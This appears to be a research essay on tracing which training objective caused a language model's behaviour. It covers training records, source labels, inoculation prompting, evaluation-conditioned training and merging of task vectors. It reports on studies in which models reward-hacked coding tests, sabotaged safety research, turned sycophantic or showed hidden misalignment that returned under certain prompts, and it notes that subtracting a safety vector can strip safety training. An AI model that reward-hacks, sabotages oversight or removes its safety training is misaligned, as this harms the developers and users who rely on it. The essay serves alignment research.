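Suppose the assistant initially asks a question in 1% of risky cases. Cost training raises this to 20%, and helpfulness training raises it to 90%. Cost training increased the logit by 3.2 and helpfulness training increased it by 3.6, so helpfulness gets slightly more than half the credit. Suppose instead that the developer skips the cost phase and does the same amount of helpfulness training. If training adjusts a single logit in small steps and the helpfulness scores stay the same, the assistant ends up asking in only 1.2% of cases.

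Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to undo a training event: replaying the saved data that came afterward, or letting the changed policy collect new data. Rege proves that replay can't, in general, recover the effect of collecting new data, even if the investigator knows the replay result for every possible continuation. In one example, the two effects have opposite signs.

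He also identifies a case where the logs are enough. The policy must affect later data only through action probabilities that the investigator knows, and the original policy must have had some chance of taking every action the changed policy would take. A language model trained on a fixed list of prompts with frozen scorers comes close to meeting these conditions. Safe RLHF fits less well, because the scorers trained for each new round could depend on the policy in ways that the action probabilities don't capture. Even in the favorable case, reweighting thousands of logged responses could give very noisy estimates.

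Indirect effects may be small over short periods. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate how removing one training sample changes the policy after several more rounds. They separate the effect on later updates that use the same data from the effect on which data the policy collects. To check the estimates, they removed groups of samples and retrained two simulated robots with newly collected data. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

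| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Later updates only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Later updates and changed data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Accounting for changed data made almost no difference. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, and correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues caution that the effect may not be small in other settings.

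Retraining without an objective captures that objective's indirect effects, because the new policy collects its own data. In the example with clarifying questions, leaving out cost lowers the final rate from 90% to 1.2%, and leaving out helpfulness lowers it to 20%. These drops add up to about 159 percentage points, more than the 89 points that training added, because each objective had much less effect without the other. When either objective would be enough alone, removing one changes little, and a developer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

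Retraining also requires several runs. In Nautiyal's experiment, the planted behavior appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts across three runs that differed only in their random seed. A 30-point difference between one run with the cost model and one without it could easily be chance.

Before removing a cost model from a new training run, a developer needs to know whether the behavior would appear without it. The developer can find out by retraining without the cost model, but not from the training record.

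### How much storage a record needs

The storage needed depends on whether the developer knows in advance which behaviors to study. The estimates below are for a run the size of Nautiyal's, with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 steps and 16 responses per step. They are based on three parts per update (helpfulness, cost and KL penalty), 500 tokens per response and two bytes per weight.

| What the developer saves | Approximate size |
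|---|---|
| Three contributions per step, for one behavior chosen in advance | 12 kilobytes |
| Every token with its log-probability and three advantages | 160 megabytes |
| A compressed sketch of each part, per step | 0.8 gigabytes |
| A compressed sketch of each part, per response | 13 gigabytes |
| Each part in full, per step | 9 terabytes |
| Each part in full, per response | 144 terabytes |

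The sketches use Nautiyal's method, which randomly assigns each weight to one of 65,536 buckets and adds up the signed values in each bucket. This approximately preserves the products needed for the record. The developer has to sketch each part after Adam rescales it, because the rescaling differs for every weight and can't be applied to the buckets later.

To compute a new behavior's gradient, the developer also needs the policy's weights from during training. Saving them at every step would take another 3 terabytes, but 20 checkpoints would take 60 gigabytes. In the digit experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, a single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, and using more checkpoints improved the match.

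The token log is small enough to keep routinely. A developer who also had the starting weights, the optimizer settings, the order of the batches, any example text and the value of $\lambda$ at each step could rerun the updates later and calculate the record for any behavior, without generating the responses again. The log has to contain the text itself. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so he had to analyze newly generated responses instead of the ones that had trained the model.

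## Can the reason for a reward be supplied in the training prompt?

A training record stays in the developer's files, so someone who has only the policy can't consult it. A developer could instead write the source of the reward into the prompt. For example, if a user asks the assistant to delete files, the developer could add a line to the input saying that a cost model will score the response.

Separate critics affect the policy only through the advantage. A label in the policy's input also changes the gradient of the log-probability, because the policy computes the probability of an action given the state and the label. Training can therefore strengthen weights that respond to the label, and the trained policy may behave differently when the label is present.

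### Adding a source label to the three histories

In the three-history example, the policy has a weight $a$ for caution in general and a weight $b$ for risk. Suppose it also has an input that is 1 on episodes that the cost model scores and 0 on all others. With a weight $m$ on this input, the logit for caution is

$$z = a + b \times \text{risk} + m \times \text{label}$$

All three weights start at zero, and the batch and advantages are the same as before. In Histories 2 and 3, the risky prompt has the label and adds 0.25 to every weight. In History 1, neither prompt has the label.

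| History | $a$ | $b$ | $m$ | P(cautious), risky, no label | P(cautious), risky, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Without the label, Histories 1 and 2 ended with the same weights. Now $m$ is 0.25 in History 2 and 0 in History 1, so an investigator who knows what the input means can tell the two histories apart.

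The label doesn't isolate everything that cost reinforced. On a labeled risky prompt in History 2, cost contributed 0.75 to the logit, but taking away the label removes only 0.25 of that. The other 0.5 is in $a$ and $b$, which also affect unlabeled prompts.

The investigator also has to trust the labels. If a helpfulness scorer had produced the advantage of +1 on the risky prompt and the developer had attached the cost label by mistake, $m$ would still be 0.25. The equal-weights proof still applies, with the label as part of the prompt, so the weights can show which label accompanied a behavior but not whether that label was correct.

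Safe RLHF would have to be redesigned somewhat to use such labels, because both of its models score every response. A developer could assign each prompt to one scorer in advance. Or the developer could let the policy respond to an unlabeled prompt, then add a label based on which objective mattered more in the scores. The policy would then train on labeled prompts paired with responses it had produced without the labels.

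### The same responses under a different prompt

The closest tested method is inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Adding the instruction doesn't change those responses, so any difference in the finished model comes from the prompt. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, and both tested it only with supervised fine-tuning.

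Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. The model then answered ordinary chat questions in Spanish and capitals too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model almost never answered chat questions in Spanish but still often used capitals.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a source label, because only some examples included the instruction. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

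The group also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful answers on unrelated topics. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the assistant as malicious and evil substantially reduced this effect on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the fault had no such benefit, nor did a meaningless string of characters.

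Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on four kinds of flawed data in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. In one test, they trained Qwen 2 7B on cheating Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model did.

Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction elicited the unwanted behavior before training, and compared this with how well the instruction prevented the behavior afterward.

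| Model | Task | Unwanted behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | Python problems | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | 0.69 |

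Small changes in the prompt's wording could matter a lot. In the divisor task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but telling it to "respond" that way reduced it much less. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) questions the result for this task more broadly, because on a version of the benchmark rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, inoculation rarely led models to reject the false claim and give the right answer.

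### Why the prompt changes what a model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the trained behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The two-weight policy shows how this could work. If an instruction raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.95, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the same training example changes the shared weights a tenth as much.

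The correlations in the table fit this explanation, as does an experiment in which Tan's group first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while a persona called Alice, which the model had learned to associate with capitals, had a weaker effect. But the explanation fits poorly with the coding results on Qwen 2 7B, where none of the inoculation prompts elicited cheating before training, yet they still reduced it afterward.

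A rival explanation, which Riché and Warncke (2026) call conditionalization, is that models tie what they learn to any fixed feature of the training prompt. They examined seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and report that even an arbitrary prompt, if it stays fixed throughout training, can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent.

Suppose the same small policy trains only on ordinary prompts, each with a label, until the logit for caution reaches 2. The weights $a$ and $m$ receive identical updates, so each ends at 1. Removing the label then lowers the probability of caution from 0.88 to 0.73, whatever the label's content.

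It's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from each mechanism. Tan's meaningless string failed, which suggests that meaning matters, at least in that setting. According to the post on conditionalization, the size of its effect seems to depend strongly on the setup. Varying the prompt's wording between examples reduced conditionalization but often made inoculation worse at suppressing the unwanted trait.

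Either mechanism could be a problem for a developer who labels cost-scored episodes. Inoculation is meant to keep an unwanted behavior from spreading beyond the training prompt, but a developer usually wants harm avoidance to spread. If the label "a cost model will score this response" already makes the assistant careful, training with that label may do little to make the assistant careful without it.

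### Inoculation with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the prompt affects both which responses the policy produces and how it learns from them. For example, a prompt that permits cheating may lead the policy to cheat sooner. The prompt's effect on learning is therefore harder to isolate than in supervised fine-tuning.

Anthropic researchers tested inoculation in this setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models learned to exploit flawed coding environments, then also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. A system prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable did not stop the cheating, but it prevented the wider misalignment more reliably than the study's other remedies. Jose and Stastny also describe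 a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

In their own experiment, Jose and Stastny used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation. Models that learned to cheat under an ordinary prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models trained with inoculation prompts also learned to cheat, but their scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

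The researchers next tried to supply the same justification before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged in a debate, and rated its own cheating responses more positively. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, higher than in any run without the documents.

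Some of that misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, mainly on one test, but the increase during training remained when the researchers left that test out. A policy can therefore describe a rewarded behavior as acceptable and still generalize from it as if it were not. This is a reason to be careful with a policy's own account of why training rewarded a behavior.

### Labels that describe the scorer

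Evaluation-conditioned training is more like a source label, because its prompts describe how an evaluator will judge the response. The evaluators used in training have known flaws. In deployment, the developer describes a better evaluator than any of them.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested this with PPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to judge whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, and agreeing earned $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which corresponded to $s$. After training, they set this label to 0%, which was outside the training range.

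| Training condition | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The shuffled labels served as a control. They added the same kind of text to the prompts but didn't match the rewards, and they brought no improvement, so the benefit depended on the labels matching the scoring. Rejecting a wrong answer was rewarded more than agreeing with it when $s$ was below 1, and less when $s$ was above 1. Only a policy with correct labels could tell which case applied.

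Results differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label in six of nine runs and kept its original tendency to agree in the other three.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted text, with labels that described the slant. When asked for unbiased text, the model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels only partly prevented the damage from slanted data. Related Claude models wrote the training text and graded the answers, which may have influenced the scores.

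A policy could learn to respond to these labels without representing why anyone chose the rewards. In the addition task, for instance, the policy would only need to check the sum when the percentage is low and agree when it is high.

### Suppressed behavior can return

A policy that learns to limit a behavior to labeled prompts may still show it under other, unexpected prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The models looked much safer when tested without a system prompt, but they gave harmful answers under some harmless prompts, including ones that asked the model to be honest or to seek the truth. The same prompts didn't have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

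GPT-4.1 can learn to adopt a Hitler persona from 90 biographical answers. One experiment used an inoculation prompt to prevent this, asking during training for an unexpected character when roleplaying. In most runs, the persona then rarely or never appeared without a system prompt, whereas it appeared 31% of the time in models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt present, it appeared almost every time. It also often appeared when the prompt told the model never to adopt an unexpected character, although results varied greatly between runs.

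Misalignment was more closely tied to the original inoculation prompt when a model trained on its own responses, as it would in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original prompt, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with about 22% after training on another model's. Similar and opposite prompts triggered misalignment only after training on the other model's responses. Training on self-generated responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

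Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts bring a behavior back. Inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Across many prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's hidden states resembled those from training, and 0.67 with text similarity. When the suppressed behavior was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for hidden-state similarity and −0.24 for text similarity.

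These results are correlational, but they suggest that leaving a source label out of the prompt may not remove the label's influence. A user who mentions an audit or an accident could put the policy into a state similar to the one the cost label produced.

A new token might avoid this problem, because ordinary prompts don't contain it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a quarantine mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behaved unsafely only in that mode. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. When tested without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents or the token. Its rate of misalignment on other topics was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

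Using the same label without first teaching its meaning didn't reduce misalignment. The results also didn't reliably carry over to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to the training prompts increased misalignment even without the token, and an ordinary inoculation prompt suppressed risky advice better.

The inoculation prompt doesn't always bring suppressed behavior back in full. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that some of the protection remained even with the prompt present.

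Developers can also train a model more directly to limit an unwanted trait to the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which 5% of examples showed a desired trait without an unwanted one. They repeated these clean examples to fill a quarter of training and paired them with varied ordinary prompts, while the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the desired trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses added weights instead of a prompt for the same purpose.

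In experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, an unwanted trait spread much more when examples of it were mislabeled with ordinary prompts, but mislabeling clean examples with the inoculation prompt made little difference. A developer who wanted caution to persist without a cost label could deliberately include some cautious examples under varied unlabeled prompts. That would make the label a poorer guide to what cost had reinforced, because more of the caution would be in weights that don't depend on the label.

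### What would a source label have to show?

A prompt can change how a behavior generalizes even when it describes the training data inaccurately. One of the three datasets that Tan and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt about a malicious, evil assistant reduced the misalignment even though none of those answers were malicious. Successful inoculation is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stored an accurate account of why training reinforced a behavior.

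Inoculation prompts describe or permit a behavior, and the labels in evaluation-conditioned training describe how an evaluator judges. None of these experiments labels episodes by whether a helpfulness scorer or a cost model supplied the reward.

A direct test would have both scorers reinforce clarifying questions on both recipes and file deletions, as in the control with exchanged reward labels, so that the policy couldn't rely on the topic. Some runs would use correct labels and others shuffled ones, as in the experiments by Harris and colleagues. Researchers could then check whether changing only the label changes how often the assistant asks. They would also need to test the assistant with no label, since most users would encounter it that way.

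## What is kept when each objective trains its own model and the weights are merged?

Even with source labels, both objectives change the same weights. A developer could instead train a separate copy of the model on each objective, then average the copies' weights into one policy. Rame, Couairon and colleagues developed this approach for reinforcement learning with several rewards in *Rewarded soups* (2023).

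### One training run per reward

The developer starts from a single pretrained model, usually one that can already follow instructions. Each reward gets its own training run from that starting point, which produces one reward-specific model per reward. The developer then takes a weighted average of the models' parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k q_k\,\theta_k, \qquad q_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k q_k = 1$$

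Here $\theta_k$ is the model trained on reward $k$, and $q_k$ is that model's share of the average. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness model and 0.10 in the harm-avoidance model, an equal average sets it to 0.20. The developer can test many values of $q_k$ on sample prompts without further training, and the merged policy takes no more compute to run than either original model.

It's surprising that this works at all. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the midpoint between two good networks could be useless. Averaging succeeds when the models have linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance holds up along the straight line between them. Rame and colleagues require, for every reward $R_k$ and every choice of shares,

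$$R_k\Big(\sum_i q_i\theta_i\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a model made by averaging two models' weights equally scores at least as high on each objective as the average of the two models' scores. If the helpfulness model scores 0.9 on helpfulness and the harm-avoidance model scores 0.5, the merged model should score at least 0.7. They call this a hypothesis because no complete theory explains when it holds. They attribute it mainly to the models' shared pretrained start, which keeps their weights close together. It generally doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch.

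### When does averaging match joint training?

After one plain gradient step, averaging the models gives exactly the same weights as training one model on the weighted sum. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared start and $g_k(\theta_0)$ the gradient of objective $k$ there. Then

$$\sum_k q_k\big(\theta_0 + \alpha\, g_k(\theta_0)\big) = \theta_0 + \alpha\sum_k q_k\, g_k(\theta_0)$$

All the copies are still the same policy at this point, so they can share one batch of responses. From the next step on, each model generates its own responses and computes gradients at its own weights, so the equality no longer holds in general.

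A model with one parameter $x$ shows the effect of different weights alone. Suppose the two objectives are

$$R_1(x) = -\tfrac12 (x-1)^2, \qquad R_2(x) = -\tfrac32 (x+1)^2$$

$R_1$ is highest at $x = 1$ and $R_2$ at $x = -1$, so the average of the two optima is 0. But the equally weighted objective has gradient $-2x - 1$, so its optimum is at $x = -0.5$, which is closer to $-1$ because $R_2$ falls off more steeply. The table shows both methods starting from $x = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

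| Steps | Model trained on $R_1$ | Model trained on $R_2$ | Equal average | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.51 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.41 | −0.83 | −0.21 | −0.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.97 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Linear mode connectivity holds here even though the average misses the joint optimum. At $x = 0$, $R_1$ is −0.5, above the −1 that the property requires, and $R_2$ is −1.5, above the required −3. The property guarantees a reasonable compromise but doesn't guarantee the one that joint training would find.

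When there is only one parameter, changing each model's share of the average fixes the problem. Rame and colleagues prove that, for objectives of this shape, each model's share should be proportional to its objective's importance times its steepness. Here the shares are 0.25 and 0.75, and the weighted average is −0.5.

With more parameters, one set of shares may not suit all of them. If a second parameter is added with the same two optima but the steepness reversed, the joint optimum is (−0.5, 0.5). The reward-specific models end at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every average of them has two equal coordinates. The best average, (0, 0), scores 0.5 below the joint optimum. Rame and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this loss, and in this example the bound is exactly 0.5.

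Separate data collection can matter more than these differences in steepness. In the earlier example, cost training first made clarifying questions more common, and helpfulness training then raised their rate to 90%. Without the cost phase, the rate reached only 1.2%. If the two objectives instead train separate models from the same 1% start, averaging the models' weights equally gives a model that asks in about 5% of cases. Adding both weight changes at full strength raises this to about 24%. Separate runs make each objective's effect clear, but neither objective can build on behavior that the other made common.

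### The sources are in the checkpoints

The separate models, or checkpoints, preserve the distinction between Histories 1 and 2 from the three-history example. These histories differ only in which scorer reinforced caution on the risky prompt. Helpfulness did so in History 1, and cost did so in History 2. The table shows what happens if each objective trains its own model for one step and the developer averages the models' weights. Each pair gives the weights $a$ (caution in general) and $b$ (caution in response to risk).

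| History | Helpfulness model | Harm-avoidance model | Merged model | P(cautious), risky | After removing harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The merged models are identical, so an investigator who receives only the merged weights still can't tell which history produced them.

A developer who keeps the starting model and both checkpoints can run the test in the last column. Define each objective's weight change as $v_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$. The merged model is then

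$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + q_h v_h + q_c v_c$$

where $h$ stands for helpfulness and $c$ for harm avoidance. Subtracting $q_c v_c$ removes harm avoidance, and the developer can measure the behavior again. In History 2, this lowers the logit for caution on the risky prompt from 0.75 to 0.25. The drop of 0.50 equals the amount that the training record credited to cost avoidance.

Researchers call a weight change such as $v_k$ a task vector, and adding or subtracting these vectors task arithmetic. After removal, the helpfulness change remains at half strength, its share in this merge. Testing the helpfulness checkpoint itself would answer a different question, because that checkpoint has the change at full strength.

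For a model with 1.5 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the starting weights and two checkpoints take 9 gigabytes. The earlier estimate for saving every objective's part of every update in a run of this size was about 9 terabytes. But the checkpoints record only each objective's total change, not when or on which prompts it happened.

### How do merged language models perform?

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an open language model, after training it to follow instructions. They used PPO to train adapters, small sets of added weights, in a separate run for each reward. In two summarization tasks, one reward model judged completeness and another judged factual accuracy. The merged models met the condition for linear mode connectivity in both tasks.

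The researchers compared these results with joint training at several fixed weightings of the two rewards. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging did worse than joint training on news articles (0.367 versus 0.340) and better on Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186). Merging needed two training runs per task, while joint training needed one for each weighting.

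The tasks were short, with outputs of 16 to 32 tokens. The group also averaged four models trained as conversational assistants, but all four reward models scored answers for adequacy, so the experiment didn't test a conflict between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used rewards that conflict directly. They trained a separate Tulu-7B model with PPO for each of six preferences. The preferences formed three opposing pairs, such as concise or thorough answers, and answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student. A simulated user picked one preference from each pair, and the researchers averaged the weights of the three matching models.

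The main baseline, Prompted-MORL, trained a single policy on all eight combinations. The prompt stated the three chosen preferences, and the update used the average of their rewards. The table gives each method's average win rate on 50 prompts against five alternatives, including the other method in the table.

| Judge | Merged models | Prompted-MORL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.23% | 52.49% |
| Human raters | 55.29% | 58.70% |

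In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the merged models 53.04% of the time, but human raters preferred them 43.79% of the time. GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels for training, so the human result is more independent. Jang and colleagues selected checkpoints by their reward on the same 50 prompts, which may have inflated the trained models' scores.

Merging made it easier to add preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained two more models and left the existing ones unchanged, while Prompted-MORL had to be retrained on all 16 combinations of preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged models won 59.06% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

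Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared merging with joint training on helpfulness and harm in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They reproduced rewarded soups by training one PPO model for each objective and averaging their weights equally, and they also trained models with Safe RLHF. Two learned scorers and GPT-4o rated the responses. Higher scores are better in every column.

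| Base model | Method | Helpfulness, scorer | Harmlessness, scorer | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Merged | 0.456 | 4.757 | 5.552 | 8.646 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 0.936 | 5.041 | 5.360 | 7.483 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Merged | 1.814 | 5.573 | 5.810 | 8.604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 1.577 | 5.444 | 5.936 | 8.436 |
| Mistral-7B | Merged | −1.805 | 2.900 | 4.897 | 8.697 |
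| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | −3.688 | 1.692 | 3.402 | 8.467 |

The merged models scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. Most of the study's results come from single runs, so the small differences may not be reliable, but merging doesn't appear to lower scores consistently here. Training the two separate PPO models on Llama-3.1-8B took 31 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 19 hours for Safe RLHF. A developer who wanted two different trade-offs would need two Safe RLHF runs, or about 38 hours, but could get both from the same two PPO models.

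### Preference vectors

Liang and colleagues' own method uses direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO and trains two models for each objective. One learns from the original helpfulness comparisons, and the other learns from the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model from the helpful one gives a helpfulness preference vector, and the same procedure gives a harmlessness vector. The developer adds both to the starting model:

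$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_h(\theta_{h+} - \theta_{h-}) + \eta_c(\theta_{c+} - \theta_{c-})$$

The coefficients $\eta_h$ and $\eta_c$ set the strength of each vector. A plus sign marks training on the original labels, and a minus sign marks training on the swapped ones.

With both coefficients at 1 on Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 2.003 for helpfulness, higher than rewarded soups and Safe RLHF, and 3.250 for harmlessness, lower than both, according to the learned scorers. Its refusal score on harmless questions was 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.189 for rewarded soups and 0.212 for Safe RLHF. Human raters also ranked it highest for helpfulness, with a win rate of 77.5%, but slightly below the other two for harmlessness.

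The low refusal score seems to come from DPO, not from merging. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO, refusal on the same model rose to 0.698. DPO also explains most of the time saved. Training four DPO models took 4 hours, while training a single DPO model on both objectives took 1 hour. That single model scored 0.739 for helpfulness and −1.594 for harmlessness, so the extra 3 hours brought a large improvement.

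A behavior's sources are harder to describe when the merge also subtracts weight changes from models trained on swapped labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding only the changes from the helpful and harmless models gave a harmlessness score of 1.265. Also subtracting the changes from the unhelpful and harmful models raised it to 3.250. Much of the final model's harmlessness therefore depends on the subtraction, and a developer needs to keep all four checkpoints to trace it.

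### Why a removal test can mislead

Liang and colleagues varied both coefficients from −1 to 1. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its vector, so the experiment is close to a removal test. On Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly in the expected directions. But they used the coefficients to control the model and didn't test whether removing a vector correctly identifies the source of a particular behavior.

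Two weight changes can have a joint effect that neither has alone. Suppose the logit for asking a question is $u \times v$, with both parameters starting at 1. In the merged model, training for helpfulness has raised $u$ to 2 and training for harm avoidance has raised $v$ to 2, so the logit has risen from 1 to 4. Removing either change alone lowers the logit by 2, so the two drops add up to 4, but merging raised the logit by only 3.

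Each change alone raises the logit by 1, and the remaining 1 comes from combining them. No scorer reinforced that part, because no scorer rated a policy with both changes. A developer can measure this interaction by testing four models: the starting model, the starting model with each change alone, and the merged model. The interaction is the merged model's logit minus the two single-change logits plus the starting logit, or $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. This needs no further training, but the number of models to test doubles with every added objective.

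Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that such interactions can be large. They added two more vectors to Llama-3.2-3B, for honesty and psychological counseling. Adding honesty to the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors raised the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 2.27. When the merge already included counseling, adding honesty lowered it only from 1.04 to 1.01. A removal test would therefore attribute 0.88 points of helpfulness to the honesty vector in the first merge and almost none in the second.

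The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors also overlap, with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.40 on the three base models (0 would mean they were at right angles). Both objectives therefore moved the model partly in the same direction, perhaps because both sets of labels favored some of the same qualities in an answer. If a behavior depends on that shared direction, removing either vector weakens it.

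A checkpoint can also contain changes unrelated to its objective. Liang and colleagues repeated PPO training with three random seeds. Across seeds, the weight changes of the helpful models had an average cosine similarity of 0.925, and those of the unhelpful models had a similarity of 0.874. But when they subtracted one model's changes from the other's, the similarity of the results across seeds was only 0.257. Much of each model's change was probably common to all the PPO runs, which also included training on ordinary example text, and so canceled in the subtraction.

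A developer could estimate this common part by running the same procedure with a constant reward. The seed results also mean that retraining a lost PPO checkpoint may not recover the change that went into a particular merge. The DPO vectors from different seeds were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.999.

A model's weight change can mix the effects of several objectives before any merging if its reward combines them. Rame and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on speed alone and, in a separate run, on speed minus a penalty for forceful actions. The second model's weight change therefore contains the effects of both speed and the penalty, so removing it would not isolate the penalty's effect.

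Removal may also weaken a behavior by damaging the model in general. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that aggressively subtracting task vectors often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks. Removing a change the developer added earlier should be safer, because it only undoes that change and doesn't push the weights in the opposite direction. A sensible control is to subtract a random vector of the same size and test the model on unrelated tasks. The survey also notes that subtracting a safety vector can undo a model's safety training, so a stored harm-avoidance checkpoint needs protection.

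### When merging fails

Task arithmetic works well for small numbers of tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes the original experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, in which merging pairs of models kept 98.9% of the specialized models' performance. Merging all eight models kept 91.2%, while one model trained jointly on the eight tasks reached 99.4%. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that merging succeeds because task vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, but they didn't test this explanation.

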